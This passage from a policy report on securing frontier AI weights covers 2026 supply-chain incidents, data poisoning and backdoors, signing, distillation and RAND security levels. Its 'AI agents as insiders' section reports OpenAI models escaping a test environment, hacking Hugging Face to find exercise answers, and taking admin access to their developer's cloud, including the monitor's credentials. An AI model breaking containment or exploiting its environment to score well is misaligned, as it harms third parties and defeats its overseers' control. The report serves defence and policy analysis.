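These cases involve customers' equipment, so they are only indirect evidence that the developers' own serving machines are the most exposed part of the chain. That claim remains plausible mainly because those machines must accept requests from the public.

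On shared cloud machines, the provider is responsible for keeping customers apart, and customers are responsible for keeping their credentials secret. In the July incident, credentials were not kept secret. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used credentials exposed on the public internet to enter four accounts on four other services. Axios adds that the models reached the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider effects on the providers or on other accounts. The barriers between customers apparently held, and better encryption inside the chips would have made no difference.

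### Outside vendors

A developer also gives access to contractors, whose computers it can't supervise as closely as its own. The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos in April 2026 used a contractor's credentials and information from the Mercor leak. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, the leaked information concerned Anthropic's past practices and helped the group guess the model's location.

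If that account is right, a flaw in a scanner exposed a package in March, the package exposed a data supplier, and the supplier's files then helped strangers find a restricted model. The contractor's access probably mattered more, since the model's address is of little use to someone who can't log in.

The group was still using the model when the story became public, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It told The Next Web that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything else outside that environment.

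### Poisoned data and altered models

The incidents so far have mostly involved stolen secrets. Someone with the same access could instead change what a model does, and the developer might not notice for a long time.

The simplest method is for an intruder who controls a model store to replace the approved weights with others, which the servers then load as usual. A subtler method is to alter the original model slightly, for instance with a short round of extra training. The altered model still does nearly everything well, so users have little reason to suspect it.

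Data poisoning happens earlier and doesn't require access to the model. It is very hard to catch by inspection because there is so much training data. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 15 billion pages at 1,000 tokens each. If an attacker had planted 1,000 pages, reviewers who read 100,000 pages chosen at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing a planted one. Automatic filters can check every page, but their designers need some idea of what to look for.

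Any of these methods can leave a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A coding model might write sound programs until its input contains a certain phrase, then start adding a security flaw. Ordinary testing will probably miss this because the testers don't know the phrase. If the trigger is any sequence of five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

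A tester can sometimes find a backdoor without the exact trigger, because the backdoor may respond to similar phrases or leave signs inside the network. Still, good results on a million test questions are weak evidence that no backdoor exists, because those questions cover only a tiny fraction of the possible triggers.

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council study, Sherman (2025) identifies poisoned training data and backdoors as the two risks that ordinary data security does not handle well. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders away from a dataset but don't help if the data was already corrupted when it arrived. He recommends filtering the data and testing the trained model for hidden behaviour, and describes both as emerging research.

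None of the 2026 incidents above is known to have involved poisoned data or altered weights. That may be because criminals can sell stolen credentials quickly. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the developer trains on the poisoned data, releases the model and sells it to someone worth attacking, though a state preparing for a conflict could wait for that to happen.

### What a signature can prove

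Digital signatures are the standard defence against swapped files. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is the one the publisher signed. Changing a single weight would make the check fail.

A provenance record adds the file's history. It lists the source code or data used to make the file, the machine that built it and the people who approved it, and each stage can sign its own entry. For a model, the record could link the weights on a server to one checkpoint, the checkpoint to a training run, and the run to particular datasets. Attestation can then establish that the server loaded those weights.

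LiteLLM's experience in 2026 shows the limits of signing. After the March attack, the company rebuilt its release system and began signing its container images. On 21 October, according to LiteLLM, that system "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The attacker had taken control of the system that makes the signatures, so the signature was valid and the checks passed.

The history of the release contained better clues. According to Help Net Security, the build records named the source repository "Berri-AI", but the real one is "BerriAI", without a hyphen. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reported that the official source code for that version did not contain the malicious program. Customers who only checked for a valid signature would have installed the release, but they could have rejected it by automatically comparing the recorded source with the expected one.

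LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so there is one less secret to steal. But an attacker who controlled the pipeline could presumably still use it to sign anything.

The table shows what the same tools can do for a model if users check every signature and nobody has stolen the signing key.

| Attack | Does the signature check fail? | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps or alters the weights after approval | Yes | Unexpected changes in the model's answers |
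| Someone alters the weights before approval | No | A provenance record with a hash of each earlier checkpoint |
| Someone takes over the release system | No | Comparison with the expected source, or a second release built independently |
| Someone poisons the training data | No | Filters on the data and tests for hidden behaviour |

In the last case, every entry in the provenance record can be true, because the developer did use those datasets and approve the result. A signature can establish that the model on the server is the one the developer approved, but that model may have a backdoor. The record is still useful because a developer that learns of a poisoned dataset can look up which models it affected.

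### Policy that follows one asset at a time

Sherman criticizes policymakers more broadly for focusing on one kind of AI data at a time. Around 2017 and 2018, many people in Washington believed the country with the most training data would lead in AI. Attention later moved to model weights, and Brackett argues that it is now moving to model outputs.

He thinks this habit makes policy lopsided. When training data seemed decisive, some policymakers and companies argued against strong privacy and security rules because such rules might slow data collection. The rules would also have helped protect weights. A government that focuses on whatever currently seems most important may therefore weaken protections it will want a few years later.

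To avoid this, Sherman divides AI data into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, APIs, and the software kits that developers use to build on the models. He proposes that companies match each component to existing security practices, find the gaps, and check how their suppliers handle the same risks.

This is a good argument against protecting weights alone. RAND's security levels, for example, could lead a company to spend heavily on preventing theft while it trains on data that nobody has checked. But a company can't use a list of seven components to decide where to spend its next million dollars. Sherman accepts that there is reason to worry about weights, and a reader could agree with him about all the neglected risks and still rank weights first. His framework leaves out chips and AI agents, so a policy based on it alone would also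 have gaps.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or changing files, instead of only answering questions. A developer that lets agents work on its own systems has to give them accounts and permissions, much as it does for staff. Gekker and colleagues make agent governance one of the four themes of their agenda, and include cases where an agent attacks the infrastructure that hosts it.

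Much of what security teams know about handling human insiders doesn't apply well to AI agents. A company can check an employee's background and rely on the fear of prison as a deterrent, but an agent has no background to check and may not respond to threats. Thousands of copies of an agent can also work at once, and a bad tendency in one is likely to be present in all of them. However, a company can record everything an agent does and switch it off without notice, which would be hard to do with employees.

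The July 2026 incident is the best public evidence that this is a practical problem. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and turned off the filters it applies to public products. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found previously unknown flaws, got out, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the exercises. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were trying to do well on the test.

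The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained it, reported it to the police, and announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had broken in. OpenAI came forward five days later. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

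Axios' summary of OpenAI's August technical report reflects worse on the company than the first announcement did. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

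Training may have contributed. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some received rewards for results they got that way. OpenAI acknowledged that this can reinforce the behaviour. An automatic grader that sees only the finished work can repeatedly reward agents for exploiting such weaknesses.

OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow research, and withdrew the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking. It also paused some work on other models. OpenAI's technical report lists stricter network and access protections, tighter isolation of running programs, regular automated security tests, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

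The effects spread beyond the two companies. Nvidia formed a security alliance with 36 other firms to share open models and defensive tools, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. In Congress, two representatives introduced the Frontier Act the week OpenAI came forward. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents and let the Commerce Department suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. It had not become law by early December.

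OpenAI had set these models hacking tasks and removed some of the usual restraints, so the incident doesn't show that any office agent is likely to attack its employer. It is stronger evidence that containment can fail, since OpenAI had described the environment as highly isolated and the models got out anyway. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

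For a developer deciding what to protect first, an agent's permissions matter at least as much as its instructions, because an agent that can't reach the signing keys can't misuse them, whatever it learned in training.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

The models took about 17,600 actions in less than a week during the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the actions failed. A person who spent five minutes on each would have needed about 183 eight-hour working days.

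This matters most for attacks that rarely work. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying spends *c*/*p* on average to succeed once. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each costs $10, a success costs $100,000 on average, which on RAND's scale only a crime syndicate or a state could afford. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the defences are just as strong, the average falls to $1,000, which an amateur could afford.

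(The prices are invented, and the formula assumes that the target doesn't react. In practice the defender may notice the first few hundred failures and block the attacker.)

Hugging Face made a similar point and added that agents increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. It tried to use leading American models for that work, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run itself. Restrictions meant for attackers had hindered a victim during an emergency, which is a reason for developers to approve trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for doing so.

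AI has also uncovered a large number of new flaws in 2026. Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone writes a fix and users install it. Until then, a public description of the flaw helps attackers choose their targets. OpenAI's agents exploited a recently disclosed flaw when they broke into the company's own systems. Defenders rely on CISA and the National Vulnerability Database (the US government's public catalogue of flaws) to keep up, but Brackett reports backlogs and funding problems affecting them.

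The flood makes it harder to follow the standard advice to wait before installing new software versions. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the security company Trend Micro recommended pinning versions and observing a waiting period. A one-day wait would have protected users from both of LiteLLM's malicious releases, which were each available for less than three hours. But every day of waiting leaves known flaws unpatched, and AI makes those flaws easier to exploit.

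A reasonable compromise is to wait a day before installing ordinary updates, but to install urgent security fixes as soon as their source has been checked. Waiting works only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so this is less of a problem than it would be if everyone relied on the first affected user to notice an attack.

### Whether ordinary hygiene is enough

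Critics of this approach point out that the attackers used old methods. Trend Micro wrote that criminals were exploiting the same infrastructure weaknesses that defenders had fought for a decade. If companies had replaced leaked keys, limited permissions and pinned their packages, most of the 2026 incidents would not have happened. On this view, competent administrators can secure the software, so it doesn't need special priority in AI security.

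The October attack on LiteLLM fits the criticism closely. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, someone mistakenly published a file containing a master key on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. More than four months later, an attacker used it to gain the access of an organisation owner. The malicious release that followed had about 49,000 downloads.

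Pinning again protected users from a bad release. At its usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, LiteLLM would have had around 230,000 in the 101 minutes before PyPI blocked the bad version. Most of those downloads were presumably of older, safe versions.

LiteLLM had suffered a similar attack seven months earlier, after which it brought in Google's Mandiant investigators and tightened its release process. One safeguard allowed only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish a release. The team loosened it in the week of the later attack so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. The attacker then used one engineer's stolen credentials to start the release and another's to approve it.

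Even simple measures are hard to carry out every time. A team with a 99% chance of correctly cancelling each leaked key will probably miss at least one in 100. The team also has to act quickly. After the October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials for access to AI models within about four and a half hours.

A developer can't carry out these measures for its suppliers, either. Perfect control of its own passwords would not have allowed Anthropic to prevent the leak at Mercor. Anthropic could have demanded better security in its contracts or given its suppliers less information, but those are procurement decisions, which a list of good password habits doesn't cover.

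Security hygiene also does little about poisoned data or backdoors. It would have limited the damage from OpenAI's agents, since some of the credentials they used were publicly exposed and at least one of the flaws was already known, but it would not have fixed the unknown flaw they used to escape.

The critics are right that the ordinary measures are well understood. That is a reason for developers to pay for these measures themselves and to adopt them first, since they are cheap and protect the weights as well. Outside money would do more for the open-source packages that thousands of organisations use but few pay to maintain. Brackett recommends that the US government fund independent security audits of the most important ones. Research on detecting backdoors and containing agents also merits outside funding, because careful administration cannot replace it.

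## Whether weights are still worth stealing when capabilities can be copied

The argument for making weights the first security priority assumes that a thief could not get similar capabilities more easily by other means. That assumption has become harder to defend since RAND made the argument in 2024. A rival can distil a model through its public interface, learn from staff how the developer built it, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. These alternatives make stealing a released model much less worthwhile, but they work less well for an unreleased one.

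### What distillation copies

In distillation, the stronger model acts as a teacher and the model that learns from its answers as a student. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as debugging code, and sends them to the teacher.
2. It keeps the good answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and throws out the rest.
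3. It trains the student to predict those answers one token at a time, as it would with any other text.
4. It tests the student and asks the teacher for more examples wherever the student is still weak.

The developer pays for each answer once and can train on it many times. A former Alibaba engineer said this is why distillation appeals to Chinese teams that are short of computing power, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

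In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 21.5 million tokens. The main training run of K2-Horizon's largest model used about 700,000 times as many. Distillation on this scale can teach a capable model a new way of working, but someone first has to pay to train that model.

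The student also learns only what the answers show. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or architecture, and it misses any ability that the prompts did not bring out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which US officials say owes much to distillation, is uneven in a way that fits this. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it took first place in a ranking of web-page code based on people's preferences. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, where some American models came close to 90. (Moonshot may simply have put more effort into code, so this is weak evidence of copying.)

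Distillation makes stealing weights less necessary, but it also makes stolen weights more useful, because a thief can distil the model too. A customer sees only the words of an answer, while someone who holds the weights can read the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is much more informative. The thief also doesn't have to worry about filters or a banned account. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Chinese developers could steal an American model and then transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 model.

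### How much of China's progress it explains

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's Michael Kratsios had called the practice "stealing" in July, according to Transformer. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competing models.

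Chinese officials had replied in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In documents Reuters examined, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make industrial AI cheaper, but does not tell companies to use American models as teachers. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests that they take the accusation seriously.

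The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither offered a measurement.

Outside commentators mostly lean towards the second view. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought distillation from Claude clearly explained some of the model's abilities, but nowhere near all of them. He noted that Kimi K3's preliminary score on a general index of AI ability fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. A sudden gain from copying should have put it above the line. But if Chinese developers had been distilling all along, the trend would already include the benefit,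 so the score is weak evidence of how much distillation has helped in total.

Interconnects AI, a newsletter, instead stresses reinforcement-learning environments, sets of practice tasks that let a model improve by trial and error. A developer can build one to resemble a well-known benchmark and raise its model's score without a teacher model. If that is a large part of the explanation, Chinese developers would need answers from American models less than Washington believes, and benchmark scores would make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice.

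### How long a rival has to wait

A rival who does none of this can wait for an open-weight model to catch up and then download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay using an index that combines benchmark results. For each major open-weight release, he calculated the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. None had by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in mid-2026.

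The lag is similar on other general measures. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete half the time and got 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, one of the main reasons to worry about a stolen model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index limited to cyber ability. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

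In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the older open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on 70 separate hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The best open models were about seven months behind in simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios and because a model might fail from poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill, though a real attacker needs both.

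These figures may all be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. If the same ratio applied to Raschka's figure, the true overall lag would be closer to six months than three.

The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more accelerators, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower on the index Mozilla used. But a stolen frontier model would need similar equipment, so anyone who could run it could probably run Kimi K3 too.

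### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A developer's methods take longer to benefit a thief than a copy of its model, but the benefit can last longer because a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A stolen model starts going out of date at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods alone halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

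The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a conversation that seems innocent
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has seen

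Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte of data, but they are enough to steal an idea that can be explained briefly. The experts considered spying through people the highest-priority threat. They also rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and deceiving staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

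To reach one of RAND's five security levels for insights, a company also has to protect the underlying weights suitably. The table lists some of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Private test copies of AI models; systems that detect intruders |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
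| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal compartments with membership lists; labelled documents; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group | Isolated networks; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; planted false information that reveals who leaked it |
| 5 | Top state on a top priority | Government-style vetting; no remote work; nobody in more than one of the top compartments |

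The levels rely mainly on compartments to protect a developer's methods, because researchers need to use the methods all day and the developer can't lock them away as it can the weights. A thief can copy the code, steal a document or get an employee to talk. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal a method to an employee who doesn't have permission to open the file containing it.

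Compartments reduce how much each leak gives away, but they don't make leaks rarer. Suppose 100 researchers all know ten important methods, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they know in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is about 63 per cent, and any leak exposes all ten methods. If the company splits the researchers into ten equal groups that know one method each, somebody is just as likely to leak, but the chance that any particular method leaks falls to about 10 per cent. However, researchers can no longer easily combine ideas from different groups, which is often how they make progress.

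In the best-known case of this kind, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, and he was later convicted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use what appears to be the same case to illustrate the risk from departing employees. According to a 2025 indictment, an employee of a major American technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start an "early-stage technology company."

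An upload leaves evidence. If the engineer had instead memorised the most useful methods and explained them to his new colleagues, prosecutors would have had much less to show a court, so convictions probably reflect the clumsier thefts. Some leaks are unintentional, since people who change jobs may not realise that a technique they use every day is a secret.

Stolen methods do not help every rival equally, because the thief still has to train a model. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. To train the same model on that many chips in the same time, DeepSeek would need methods 12.5 times as efficient. At one halving every eight months, that is about 29 months of progress by the whole field, far more than any measured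 American lead. (The calculation ignores DeepSeek's other chips, and the pace may have changed since 2023.)

Stolen weights can be used without a training run, so they are more valuable to a rival short of chips. A rival with plenty of chips might prefer to steal the training methods. Weights also reveal some of those methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

### What a thief gains from an unreleased model

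The main reply to the sceptics is that developers don't release their strongest models straight away. Outsiders can't prompt a model that has no public interface, so they can't distil it. The Cipher Brief argues that these internal models are the most valuable targets for China, particularly those that developers use to speed up their own AI research. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the hacking in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence that internal models can have important capabilities.

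Keeping a model unreleased does not always prevent outsiders from using it. The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos through a contractor's account did not have the weights, but it could presumably have collected the model's answers for distillation. Still, distilling through a borrowed account is slow and easy to cut off.

The table compares the two kinds of theft by how many months a thief would have the model before an equally good one became available for download. It uses a lag of three months for overall ability and six and a half months for hacking, both counted from the model's public release. The dates in the first column are invented.

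| When the thief has the model running | Months gained, overall ability | Months gained, hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 1 | 4.5 |
| On release day | 3 | 6.5 |
| Three months before release | 6 | 9.5 |
| Six months before release | 9 | 12.5 |

A model that an open-weight rival has already matched is worth almost nothing to a thief. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.1 reached that point on 4 November. (A thief might still want it for some skill on which the open model is weaker.)

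Any delay in copying the weights reduces these figures. If outbound transfers are limited to one megabit per second, copying a terabyte takes 93 days. A thief who started on release day would finish at about the time an equally good open model appeared, and would have gained nothing in overall ability. Tenfold compression would cut the transfer to nine days and restore most of the gain. A developer therefore only has to delay theft of a released model until open-weight competitors catch up, but its defences have to protect an unreleased model for months longer. The developer can keep fewer copies of an unreleased model, though, because it doesn't need to be in every data centre that serves the public.

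A gain of three months probably wouldn't justify an expensive theft for a company that wanted to sell the model, but it might for an intelligence service. A few weeks with a better hacking model could be enough to plant access in another country's networks that would remain after everyone else had caught up. A lead of a few months is also a larger advantage in ability when AI is improving faster.

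The table probably understates the value of unreleased models, because it assumes that open-weight developers would catch up on the same schedule even if they couldn't distil the model. If the American official is right that distillation is the main reason for China's progress, open-weight developers would take much longer to match a model that stayed private, and stealing it would be worth correspondingly more. If distillation is a minor factor, they would catch up nearly on schedule anyway. People who blame distillation for the narrowing gap therefore have more reason than most to want strong protection for unreleased weights.

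The most useful missing number is how long developers have a model before they release it. They could provide it by recording when each model first reached a given score internally and sharing those dates with government evaluators, if not the public. The Cipher Brief argues that American officials should learn much more about internal models, because Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than the officials do.

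Researchers could estimate the effect of distillation by training two copies of the same student model, one with a teacher's answers and one without, and comparing them on private tests. American developers could also track the open-weight lag after they block bulk collection of answers. If the lag grew well beyond its usual range of roughly two to six months at release, that would be good evidence that distillation had been a major reason it was so short. If it stayed about the same, a rival that stole even an unreleased model would gain little more than the usual few months plus the time the developer had kept the model private.

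## What it would take to keep out a state, and who would have to pay

A state that stole an unreleased frontier model could gain most of a year in AI development, so the developers of those models have the most reason to defend against states. In December 2026 the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, could not yet do so. The Financial Times reported that security assessments put both at or slightly below SL3, the RAND security level for stopping a crime syndicate or an insider.

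### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at SL3 (Free Press Journal, 2026). No organisation certifies the levels, so another assessor might have placed the companies slightly higher or lower.

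More importantly, a capable state could probably get in, whatever the rating. Anthropic had conceded this in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, explains that the company's protections are aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that higher standard.

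Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

The risk report lists ten controls. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, hardware keys for logging in, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell where the weak points are. (That is reasonable, since the readers include attackers, but it means the list is not much evidence of how well the controls work.)

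OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarised.

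The August report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objected that ASL-3 was not enough for a model whose theft would be "extremely bad."

Anthropic expects the job to get harder, according to rud.is. New computing capacity keeps arriving from cloud providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. The company's success against distillation also makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because stricter customer checks make it harder to copy a model through its answers.

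### What SL3 asks for

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies SL3 as 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalogue that US federal agencies use. RAND expects that a company could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months.

The list makes SL3 much easier to audit. An assessor could report that a company has 250 of the 262 controls and name the missing twelve, which is far more useful than a rating of "slightly below level three." The count wouldn't measure how secure the company is, because one of the missing controls might leave open the route an attacker chooses.

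A company that started when RAND published the list in late August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. That schedule is plausible if the company gives the work priority. In 2024 RAND judged that developers could adopt its most urgent recommendations within a year, but more than two years later the two leading developers were reportedly still at or below SL3. Anthropic's experience is mildly encouraging. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that the standard as a whole had proved feasible.

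SL3 would not keep out a state, but it would force a state to use methods that cost more or risk exposure. It would also stop many of the criminals whose abilities AI is improving. The next level, SL4, is the first aimed at state-backed groups. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's current practice falls well short of that recommendation.

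### A data centre designed against states

For SL5, RAND proposes what it calls a secure inference data centre, which would run finished models for users who need protection from the most capable states. The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically reach the rest.

Some of the connections are data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A common kind is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back along it even if an attacker fully controls the software. An inference service would need one such link for incoming requests and another for outgoing answers. An intruder could still try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers, so the outgoing link needs a rate limit and ideally the kind of answer-checking that Rinberg and colleagues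 proposed.

The most sensitive components would have formal proofs of correctness. Engineers write an exact statement of what a component must do, then prove mathematically that the program or circuit always does it. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. But a proven component can still be insecure if the statement is wrong or incomplete, or if the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Rowhammer attacks, for example, violate assumptions about hardware by flipping bits in memory.

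Proofs also get much harder as programs grow. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, far too many to prove correct. RAND therefore keeps features to a minimum and designs the important parts for this one purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

This explains the limits RAND admits. The software has to stay fixed, because a change could invalidate a proof. The site can have only limited connectivity, so a model there couldn't browse the web or work freely inside a customer's systems, which is much of what people now pay for. Few people can enter the building, which slows repairs. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

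RAND says developers could build one today with proven technologies, but it also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping. So the evidence so far is that the design's parts work, which is weaker than evidence from attempts to break into an actual building.

The design also leaves out training, so a state could steal a model before it reached the secure site. Suppose a model spends four months on research clusters, where a state has a 2 per cent chance of stealing it each month, and then a year in service. If the monthly risk stays the same during that year, the total chance of theft is about 28 per cent. Moving the model to a site with a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent for that year cuts the total to about 9 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first four months, when a thief would also gain the most.

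### A sealed module for the weights

Another proposal is the tamper-proof module for weights that Gekker and colleagues' experts list among their priorities. The closest existing device is the hardware security module that banks use for encryption keys. It does calculations with a key but never releases it, and many versions erase the key if someone opens the case. A weight module would protect an AI model's weights in the same way. It would take in prompts and return answers, and the weights would exist outside it only in encrypted form.

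The obstacle is the size of the hardware. An encryption key fits on a small chip, but a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 Nvidia H100s, which can draw 700 watts each, so the seal would have to enclose about nine kilowatts of electronics and their cooling. A technician couldn't replace a broken accelerator without triggering the erasure. The operator could then reload the model from an encrypted copy, but would face more downtime and need more spare machines.

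In return, the module would address physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from what their enclaves cover. A developer that rents servers would no longer have to trust every technician and executive at the cloud company.

Nevo, a co-author of RAND's original study of weight security, wants the US government to help develop such hardware. The government already has anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes refused to share, and he recommends that it license or release what it can. He also wants public funding for protections that work across a whole cluster of accelerators, at least until the technology is ready for testing in realistic conditions. A module that protects only one server would be of limited use for large models.

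### Whether a start now would be enough

In 2025 Nevo wrote that if American security suddenly depended on protecting frontier AI from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He proposed a government-led sprint of two to three years. Thiergart, who leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, described it in May 2025 as about 40 people from across the industry. It aimed to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028.

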